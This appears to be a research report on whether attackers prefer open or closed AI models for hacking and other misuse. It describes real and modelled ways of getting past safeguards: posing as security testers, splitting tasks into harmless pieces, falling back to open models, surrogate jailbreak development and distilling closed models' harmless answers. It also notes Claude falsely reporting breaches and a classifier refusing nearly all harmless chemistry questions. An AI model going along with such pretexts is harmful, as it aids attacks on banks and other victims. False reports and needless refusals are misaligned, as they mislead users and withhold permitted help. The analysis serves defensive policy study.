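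A surrogate attack adds the cost of running an open model to the cost of using the closed one. The attacker needs a private copy of the open model, because hosts normally return only a model's answers, not its internal computations. The copy can run on a home GPU if a small model resembles the target closely enough. The surrogate could still save money if it greatly reduced the number of attempts on the closed model, and so the number of banned accounts.

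### A novice, a criminal group and a state agency

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, including money, technical skill, infrastructure and time. Attackers at his lowest financial level have less than $1,000, and the least skilled attackers at his lowest technical level can only type prompts into existing interfaces. This table shows what a novice at both levels could buy for $1,000.

| Route | What $1,000 buys |
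|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, paid by the token | About 840 runs of the network attack |
| GLM-5.2, paid by the token | About 21 runs |
| Opus 4.6, paid by the token | About 11 runs, if the safeguards allowed them |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight rented B300s | About 11 hours |

The hosted open model is the cheapest route for this novice, unless their task is easy enough for a small model on a computer they already own. It needs no set-up, and GLM-5.2 accepts many technical hacking requests without a jailbreak. A novice could also use a closed model for anything it doesn't refuse, and a few questions would cost little. Developing a jailbreak or a surrogate attack would take far more effort, because they would first have to learn how. The main drawback of the hosted model is that the provider keeps records, though someone acting on impulse may not think much about that.

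A criminal group with $50,000 and a member who can manage servers has more choice. Renting two B300s around the clock for 30 days would cost about $15,600 at the November price, enough to run an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that no host can switch off. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need eight, at about $62,500, so the group could afford it only by running it part-time or finding cheaper machines. A hosted open model would be cheaper for routine work, but losing an account in the middle of an intrusion could cost more than the rent. The group would therefore do best to pay a host for ordinary tasks and rent its own machines for work that a host might notice.

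Jailbreaking a closed model becomes cheaper for the group only when the open model usually fails. A stronger closed model may be able to help breach a well-defended company when GLM-5.3 can't, and paying a specialist for several hours to jailbreak it costs little compared with a large ransom. Even then, the jailbreak has to keep working throughout the attack, and the closed model's provider gets a record of it.

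For a state agency, money hardly affects the choice. Zhang's highest levels describe organisations with more than $10 million, their own large facilities and at least six months to work. They can easily afford a GPU server, so their main risk is exposure. A foreign company that finds an agency's requests in its logs may ban the accounts, publish the agency's methods or warn its targets. An open model on the agency's own machines avoids these risks, so it is the better choice for any task it can do.

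A state agency is the attacker most likely to need more than an open model can do, because its targets are often well defended. It has the experts to develop jailbreaks and the money to run several surrogate models at once. Some agencies may not need to attack a closed model at all, since developers sometimes give governments access without system-level safeguards, as they did for CAISI's and AISI's tests. An agency of a country the developer considers hostile would have to either jailbreak the model, which the provider might detect, or steal its weights, which would cost much more but give the agency a private copy.

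## Which models do malicious users choose in practice?

In 2026, criminals used open and closed models side by side, and at least one group tried the closed model first because a simple lie was often enough to get it to help. The campaigns that investigators have described only partly match what we would expect if attackers considered only money and effort. In that case, most should use an open model and turn to a closed one only when the open model fails.

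### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-known case involving a closed model is the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* (Tangermann) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

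The hackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes reported getting into a system when it had not, so the hackers had to check its work. These false reports may have been ordinary model errors rather than an effect of the jailbreak.

The group accepted the risk of leaving records with a foreign company. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 and banned the accounts over the following ten days. At that time, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, according to AISI's unpublished tests, so the group may well have needed Claude.

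### CyberCartel tried Claude first and Kimi second

Open models were much stronger by the autumn of 2026, but CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012, still preferred Claude. The security start-up Straiker found that the group had aimed an automated system at more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. According to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, CyberCartel built the system on PentAGI, an open-source framework for automated security testing.

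SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* describes how the group divided the work among several AI models. Grok collected information about the targets from the web. Four agents running versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet looked for the best way in, and another Claude model directed the operation. If Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Moonshot's Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system used malicious code the group had already written.

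The agents collected passwords and customer data and got into some bank accounts with little human help. A copy of the group's database from 24 September held 4,493 records, and Straiker counted more than 200 security flaws in the targets' systems, some previously undocumented. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that the 400 institutions were targeted, not necessarily breached, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. DonanımHaber adds that Straiker gave no figure for the money taken.

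CyberCartel got past Claude's safeguards by describing its requests as academic work, authorised tests or internal security checks. In Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3, Claude had refused a request that made a similar claim. The group may have used different versions of Claude or a more convincing story, but its success suggests that the comparison overstated how well Claude resists such lies in practice. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that the group doesn't appear to have used the restricted Mythos models.

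CyberCartel also built its system on the assumption that Kimi would refuse some requests. The group was therefore probably using the official model, perhaps through a hosting company, rather than a copy with its safeguards removed.

### Why an attacker might try both

The earlier formulas assumed that an attacker chooses one route. If a refusal comes quickly and costs almost nothing, an attacker can try the closed model and fall back on the open one, as CyberCartel did. The chance of success is then

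p × C × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × O

The best public closed model completed the 32-step network attack seven times in ten, and Kimi K3 completed it once in ten. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and doesn't make the closed model less capable. The closed model alone would then succeed 35% of the time and the open model alone 10%, while trying both in turn would succeed 40% of the time. It's then worth trying the closed model first whenever its jailbroken answers are better than the open model's, even if the jailbreak rarely works.

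A surrogate that raises the jailbreak's success rate from p to q would add

(q − p) × (C × (1 − t) − O)

The surrogate gives the attacker no advantage once the open model is as good as the jailbroken closed one. A capable open model also makes each refusal less of an obstacle, because the attacker can send the request to the open model instead.

The formula leaves out the risk of exposure. For someone who fears a ban or a police investigation, every request to a closed model adds to that risk, even if the model refuses it. CyberCartel apparently thought the risk was acceptable, but it eventually lost access to Claude when Anthropic revoked the credential the group was using, after Straiker shared its findings.

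### Open models in real attacks

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent written instructions to an open Qwen model from Alibaba running on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and then ran the commands the model returned. The commands collected information about the infected computer and copied documents.

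A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so the model probably added flexibility rather than new ability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites similar uses. Google found that attackers have AI write one-off scripts during an operation, and the security company CrowdStrike found that they use it semi-autonomously to write implants, programs that keep an intruder inside a victim's system. Saxe argues that open models matter more to attackers than the restricted closed ones that get most of the attention.

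A campaign against South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026 supports him. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI agents to run security tests. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that ARTEX ran mainly on the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, probably accessed through a reseller. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions.

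The attacker stole data from several organisations, and at one bank reportedly broke into a service that brokers use to check on loan applications. Researchers think, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The records include a request for a résumé presenting the campaign's results and questions about where criminals sell stolen Korean data. The Paypers concludes that such tools can let one person carry out several intrusions in a short time.

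DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was probably a sensible choice for this work. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron says that finding and exploiting common website flaws is basically solved for open models, and that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performs comparably to the best closed models on these tasks. It is also cheap. SC Media reports that when Semgrep tested another open model, GLM-5.2, each flaw found cost about $0.17, roughly an eighth of the price with the closed models.

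Attackers may care about reliability as well as price. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain why their company, Hacktron, tests open models for its defensive work. They find an outright refusal easier to deal with than a hidden restriction, which can make a closed model perform worse on security tasks without warning. A criminal who can't tell whether a closed model is restricted has the same problem.

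### Criminal chatbots and Forescout's test

Criminals also sell access to chatbots advertised for malicious use. In July 2025, the security company Forescout published a test of 50 models from three sources: open models on Hugging Face, tools from criminal forums and Telegram channels, and commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, some of the criminal tools, including WormGPT and GhostGPT, were customised versions of publicly available models.

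Forescout tested the models on two tasks that required finding a flaw in a short piece of code and two that required writing a working exploit. Even on the easiest task, 48% of the models failed, and 93% failed the harder exploit task. All 16 open models did poorly on all four tasks. The criminal tools did better but were unstable, formatted their answers badly and could handle only short texts. The commercial models did best, and three of them completed the harder exploit task, though their safeguards sometimes interfered.

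An attacker who wanted an exploit in 2025 therefore had a reason to try jailbreaking a commercial model. The gap between commercial and open models had been even wider in 2024, when researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave several models descriptions of 15 known flaws. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reports that GPT-4 exploited 87% of them and that the other models, including the open ones, exploited none.

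However, few criminals seem to have acted on that advantage. Forescout found no clear evidence of attackers reliably using AI to discover and exploit new flaws. In the forums it studied, experienced criminals were mostly sceptical of AI, and enthusiasts tended to be beginners. People who found AI useful used it for routine jobs such as writing standard code, which an open model could also do.

### A harder test in October 2026

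Forescout's results are now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can write exploits that no open model could write in 2025. But closed models still did better on the hardest work in a recent comparison, which used PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. The flaws can let an attacker run code on a web server without a password, and about 70% of websites run PHP.

Hacktron gave five models an exploit that already worked on one server and asked them to adapt it to another server running a typical installation of the wiki software MediaWiki. The exploit depends on how each server arranges its memory, so a version written for one server rarely works on another.

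| Model | Type | Outcome | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Worked locally, failed on the target | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Never completed the first step | Over 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Never completed the first step | Over 18 hours | $120 |

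This was a single test with one result per model. If all five models had been equally capable, both successes would have gone to the two closed ones about one time in ten. Hacktron also works with OpenAI, which makes one of the two models that succeeded. Moonshot had removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which may partly explain the model's failure, although it had scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The Russian news item *GLM-5.3* reports that in another test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to successfully attack six releases of the browser Firefox, but failed against the well-defended Chrome after spending about $100,000.

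### What the record leaves out

Records of misuse overstate the share that involves closed models. A closed model's developer can search its logs for suspicious accounts and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did in 2025. Zhang points out that an open model's developer can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. People who run a private copy also leave no record with a hosting company.

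Public reports could greatly undercount malicious use of open models. Suppose attackers ran 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. If providers detected 20% of the closed-model campaigns, and researchers discovered 2% of all campaigns through attackers' mistakes, the public would hear of about 22 closed-model cases and two open-model ones. The real detection rates are unknown, so we can't correct for this by simply scaling up the number of reported open-model cases.

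Cases that researchers discover from attackers' own systems are more informative, because discovery doesn't depend on which model the attacker used. Researchers discovered the Korean campaign because the attacker had left folders of session records open on the internet. Straiker's evidence on CyberCartel included a database from the group's systems. In both cases, attackers had used open and closed models together. But this method finds careless attackers, and two cases are weak evidence of how common the combination is.

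None of these accounts mentions a surrogate attack. Attackers who could get Claude's help by claiming to be security testers had little need for one. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks took place, because a provider that detects a jailbreak can't tell whether the attacker first developed it on an open model. A group skilled enough to do that would also be less likely to leave its folders open.

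### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, a series of serious security flaws became public within days of each other, and people soon called it "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* covers five of them.

| Problem | Fix or containment | Known harm by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, in the PHP language | 21 October | Intruders took over 24 firewalls |
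| A flaw in Brotli, which decompresses web data | 21 October | Exploited, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, but few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Criminals installed cryptocurrency miners and other software |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software | 21 October | None reported |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, a company that certifies websites | Blocked from 17 October | None confirmed |

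The general rise in discovered flaws began earlier. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an Epoch AI count in which critical flaws reported by some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 in a typical month now.

The PHP2Shell disclosure fairly clearly resulted from work by the security company Calif, whose researchers found an exploitable flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, through an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the PHP Foundation had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*, the security company Wiz independently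 found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. However, OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* reports that Calif's researcher Ryan Austin says he used no special models or tools that others couldn't get.

Hacktron also credits the GitLab discovery to a researcher with access to the best closed models. So the known AI contribution to the wave came mainly from defenders who used closed models and reported the flaws so that others could fix them. No public evidence links any of the five disclosures to an open model.

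Less is known about the attacks that followed. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before its public disclosure, and could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaw. The security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the servers of the group that took over the 24 firewalls, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. The group did get the exploit to work on real targets, though many firewalls run identical software, so adapting it once may have been enough for several of them.

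### Lambert's prediction and his second thoughts

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that the spread of hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview could have severe consequences. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, came to think that such warnings were exaggerated. A little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the model had reached Mythos Preview's level and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought harm would accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

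In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He largely stands by what he wrote but admits that he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He thinks he should have defined "fine" more precisely, since he expects the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult adjustment. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who described a new period of instability without predicting disaster.

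His main argument is that an exploit is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, works only if someone visits a website that the attacker has set up. Hacktron similarly argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, whereas cryptocurrency and access to AI models are easy to turn into cash, so many serious flaws may never attract much crime.

Evidence since then supports part of Lambert's view. Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell reached the hundreds of thousands within two hours of its disclosure, but two weeks later Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. About two-thirds of the vulnerable machines that Wiz could see on the internet were no longer exposed after one week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine.

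The small number of confirmed break-ins is not yet reassuring. Confirmed breaches usually surface weeks or months later, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*). In November, the security company Check Point reported PHP2Shell attacks on organisations in several countries, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). Lambert's original evidence had the same weakness, because CyberCartel and the attacker in South Korea were both active by late September, before most people had heard of either campaign.

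The October wave is also a poor test of his claim about Mythos Preview's weights. Researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models and kept them quiet for about two months while the PHP project prepared fixes. If criminals had had the same ability in April, they might have found the flaws first and told nobody. If Hacktron is right that attackers can't yet rely on open models for the hardest exploits, GLM-5.3's record can't settle the question either, because the limited damage since August may partly reflect the model's limitations.

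## Can closed models make open models more dangerous?

When Claude refused a request from CyberCartel, the group's system passed the whole request to Kimi. An attacker can also divide one job between a closed model and an open one, or train an open model on a closed model's answers. In either case the closed model may receive only harmless questions, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. They still need the closed model's answers, so its developer has some influence over what people can do with open models.

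### Splitting a job between two models

Many harmful jobs combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what happens when a closed model does the difficult part and an unrestricted open model does the harmful part. Given the whole job, the closed model refuses and the open model does it badly.

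In their main experiment, they tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which someone might try to slip into a shared software project. They used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. They also ran each model alone, once on the whole job and once on the two parts separately. The second of these runs shows whether splitting the job is enough or the attacker needs two different models.

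This table shows the better of each open model's two solo results, and its result when it worked with Claude 3 Opus, which was Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25 points |
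| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6 points |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0%, even with the job split, because it nearly always refused the harmful part. The smallest open models gained little from its help, probably because they could not do even the easy part well. Mixtral, the best open model on its own, also gained little. The models in between gained the most. This resembles the earlier invented example of surrogate attacks, but five models are too few to establish a pattern.

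Combining open and closed models also helped with other tasks. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral succeeded 11% of the time alone and 22% with Claude 3 Opus. On requests for explicit pictures of people in unusual settings, an open image model succeeded 2% of the time alone and 30% with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones and colleagues also tried to write posts that would turn people against a politician, but tested the posts only on users simulated by GPT-4.

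GPT-4's judgements of the code may be wrong too, and a language model wrote the programming and hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues accepted these weaknesses because experts would otherwise have had to check 12,000 outputs. They also did not try hard to jailbreak the closed models, and they expect stronger jailbreaks would have beaten the combination on some tasks.

### When the closed model's help matters

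The chance of getting past the safeguards and the jailbreak tax no longer matter if the closed model gets only harmless requests. Suppose the closed model completes the difficult part with probability H, the open model completes it with probability h, and the open model completes the harmful part with probability E. Then

Gain from adding the closed model = (H − h) × E

If H is 80%, h is 20% and E is 90%, the closed model raises the attacker's chance of success from 18% to 72%. If a better open model raises h to 75%, the gain falls to 4.5 percentage points. Like the earlier formulas, this is only an illustration, and it assumes the parts fit together once both are done.

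A closed model's harmless help is useful to an attacker if the closed model is better than the open one at ordinary tasks such as programming. General benchmarks measure that gap better than they measure the gap in exploit skills. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on those benchmarks, so an attacker using it would have had less to gain from this help than an attacker using Llama 2 had in 2024, when open models were much weaker.

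Some jobs don't divide this way. Most of the difficulty in attacking a browser is in writing the exploit, which a closed model's safeguards may recognise as hacking. An open model can write an entire scam message because no part of it is hard.

Stronger refusals can't prevent this misuse, because the closed model never gets a request that it should refuse. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with others, and test again whenever someone releases a new model that an attacker could add. This would help measure the risk, but preventing the misuse would probably require watching for suspicious patterns across many harmless requests.

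### Training an open model on harmless answers

An attacker who splits a job needs the closed model every time, but one who fine-tunes an open model on the closed model's answers needs it only to collect those answers. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied this method by collecting a closed model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to a dangerous one, then fine-tuning open models on them.

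They chose chemical weapons as the dangerous field and tested the models on eight tasks that Anthropic had used to evaluate its own safeguards. The open models were copies with their refusals already removed. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's closed model, compared each answer with reference answers from other models. The researchers measured how much of the gap the training closed:

Share of gap recovered = (trained model − original model) / (closed model − original model)

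Each term is a score for the quality of a model's answers. Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 39% of the gap for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 25% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training on chemistry textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, recovered little or made the model worse. The gain therefore seems to have come from the closed model's skill, not from extra practice or facts anyone could look up.

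The subject of the harmless questions mattered a great deal. Answers about the closest harmless branch of chemistry recovered 34% of the gap in one comparison, but biology answers recovered only 17%, and general science and engineering answers recovered even less. Kaunismaa and colleagues think this may help defenders, because a developer might only have to restrict a narrow set of harmless subjects.

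Restricting harmless answers hurts honest users. Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested a Claude system with strict classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions, including some very basic ones. They then found harmless questions on other subjects that it would answer. Training an open model on those answers recovered 49% of the gap, about the same as training on answers from an unguarded Claude model.

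The automated judge preferred the same answer as chemical weapons experts 88% of the time, but when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score for only about half of them. A single wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, so a higher score may not mean that anyone could follow the instructions successfully. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory. Even a recovery of 39% left the open model well short of the closed one.

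### What safeguards still prevented

Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two training sets generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One contained harmless chemistry answers, and the other contained answers about chemical weapons, which safeguards are meant to block. Training on the harmful set recovered 51% of the gap, and training on the harmless set recovered 34%. Safeguards that blocked all the harmful answers would therefore have reduced the recovery by about a third.

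In terms of the earlier formulas, if an open model starts with success rate O and training recovers a share g of the gap, its new success rate is

O + g × (C − O)

If O were zero and answer quality translated directly into success, the open model would reach 34% of the closed model's success rate with harmless answers, or 51% with harmful ones. The closed model's safeguards therefore affect what someone can do with the open model, even if that person never sends the closed model a message.

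Stronger closed models can undo this protection. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus recovered 71% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own harmful answers did. The gap is measured against the older Claude, so the result doesn't mean Llama nearly caught up with Claude 4 Opus. It suggests that an existing open model can become more dangerous whenever someone releases a better closed one.

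Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore suggest that, before a release, developers of open models test what such training would add and allow for future improvements in closed models. They also suggest that developers of closed models vet users who want advanced scientific help. Several members of the team worked at Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that make distillation harder, but their results also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards.

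### Anthropic's accusations of distillation

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
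| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Long tasks with tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Long coding tasks, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with ordinary customers' requests. It says it identified the companies from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

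Those details would be strong evidence if outsiders could check them, but Anthropic published a summary without the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies and used the accusations to argue for US controls on chip exports.

Anthropic warned that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Losing the safeguards probably matters less than the abilities the models gain, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals. A distilled model might even learn to refuse some requests, if the training answers include refusals.

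Anthropic's defences include detection of coordinated activity across accounts, stricter checks on some kinds of account, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The Insider reports that in April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on attempts to copy their models. These measures are best suited to stopping large-scale collection. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers in most of their experiments, roughly 1/700 of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. A group seeking one narrow ability would be much harder to notice.

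According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the companies' phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with abuses such as false identities and jailbreaks. He worries that the confusion will lead to laws that hurt American companies building on Chinese open models. His distinction is useful here because the harm comes from the abilities an open model gains, whether or not its developer broke any rules to get a closed model's answers.

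### Did Moonshot distill Kimi K3 from Claude?

The dispute grew when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied on 21 July that the model came from distillation. According to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*, he credited three in-house techniques: a more efficient training algorithm, a way of handling long texts with less computation, and a change in how information moves between the model's layers. These could explain how Moonshot could afford to train such a large model. They don't rule out distillation, because a company can train a model of its own design on another model's answers.

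The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching US models without detection. He said the government had information to this effect but did not publish it with the accusation. The Insider reports that Chinese officials had earlier called similar claims baseless.

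A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public only 15 days before Kimi K3. Shen (2026) also reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said that Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May.

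The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of Kimi K3's ability. Fable could still have contributed to the last stage of training. The interval may also have been a little longer than Xian said, since Anthropic's safety document for Fable dates from June. His reply also doesn't address the exchanges with older Claude models that Anthropic described in February, months before Kimi K3 came out.

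*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten runs when it had no instructions about its identity, while Z.ai's GLM named itself correctly every time. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, found that the answer depended strongly on how he worded the question, with most of the false claims coming from a single wording. A model could also pick up the name from ordinary web pages, since many of them contain Claude's answers. The behaviour suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much there was or how Moonshot got it.

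Moonshot did use distillation in some form. According to the notes on its technical report in *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, the company trained nine specialised versions of the model, then trained the final one on several teachers. The teachers were apparently those nine versions, which would make this the ordinary, accepted kind of distillation.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak exploits?

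Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but completed no browser exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain both results. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the model would have learned programming and office work, which Claude helps with freely. It would have learned little about exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. The abilities that Anthropic accused Moonshot of seeking include coding but not hacking, which fits this explanation.

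However, we would see the same results if Moonshot had used no Claude answers and hadn't trained for hacking. GLM-5.2 scored even lower than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic accused in February. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did far better after the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. A lack of specialised training therefore seems at least as good an explanation for Kimi K3's zero.

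Moonshot's later model is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's explanation. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro more than doubled Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench, even though the company says it had removed hacking data from the training. If both claims are accurate, much of the improvement came from better general ability or from training that Moonshot didn't count as hacking.

Specialised training data can also greatly improve a model's performance. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5 on worked examples of security tasks, which raised its score on CyberGym from 29.6% to 58.1%. The resulting model, OpenAegis, beat the larger GLM-5.2 by almost 15 points. Developers could get examples like these from a closed model, an open one or human experts, so blocking one source slows them only if the others are worse or more expensive.

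### How safeguards can affect people who use only open models

If open models learn partly from closed ones, the hazard-domain gap depends partly on how well closed developers guard their models' answers. Strict safeguards would keep the most directly dangerous answers out of the next open model's training data, so the hazard-domain gap would close more slowly than the gap in general ability. A criminal who downloads that open model would get less help from it, even if they have never used a closed model.

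The chemistry experiment is the best evidence for this effect, since it directly compared training on harmful and harmless answers. In hacking, the evidence is only suggestive, because Kimi K3's weakness has other plausible causes and GLM-5.3 caught up quickly. The effect is probably stronger where it is difficult for a model to practice. A developer can let a model attack test software millions of times and check automatically whether each attack worked, but can't do the same with a chemical synthesis, so a closed model's answers are harder to replace.

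Jailbreaks can weaken this protection too. Someone who jailbreaks a closed model once, and collects enough harmful answers before the developer notices, could train an open model on them and publish it. Other people could then use the improved model without a jailbreak, and the closed model's developer could not withdraw it. A surrogate attack on the closed model could therefore be worthwhile for a group that intends to train an open model, even if each answer alone were of little use.

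## Do capable open models make safeguards on closed models pointless?

According to the weakest-link argument, safeguards on closed models achieve nothing once an equally capable open model exists, because anyone the closed model refuses will use the open one instead. Versions of this reasoning now appear in AI companies' safety policies. The argument became a practical question in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a reported jailbreak. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2.

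### The argument and its premises

The name comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who wrote about weakest-link goods in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so if the walls have heights s1 to sn,

Protection of the island = min(s1, s2, …, sn)

Raising any wall except the lowest adds nothing. In the AI version, the walls are the safeguards on every model that can do a particular harmful job, and an attacker uses whichever model gives way most easily. The argument needs four premises:

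- **Equal ability:** The open model does the harmful job as well as the closed one.
- **Equal access:** The open model costs the attacker no more money, skill or risk.
- **Switching:** Everyone whom the closed model refuses moves to the open one.
- **No other benefit:** Safeguards do nothing useful except withhold help.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows, and safeguards are worse than useless because they also get in the way of honest users. If a premise is only partly true, safeguards keep part of their value. In the earlier notation, where the closed model is at least as good as the open one and both cost the same to use,

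Reduction in the attacker's success = C − max(O, p × C × (1 − t))

Safeguards that nobody could get past (p = 0) would have cut an attacker's chance of completing the 32-step network attack from 70% to 10%, Kimi K3's success rate. On Anthropic's browser-exploit test, the same safeguards would have cut it only from 13.7% to 12.2%, GLM-5.3's success rate. Some people refused by a closed model may also give up instead of switching to an open one. If 80 of every 100 switched to an equally good open model and 20 gave up, safeguards would still prevent a fifth of the misuse.

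Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. A landowner with a low wall loses their own land in a flood, so everyone has a reason to keep up with their neighbours. The developer of an open model has much less reason, because it gains users from publishing the weights while most of the harm falls on other people. The comparison explains why one weak model matters so much, but it gives no reason to expect developers to fix the problem on their own.

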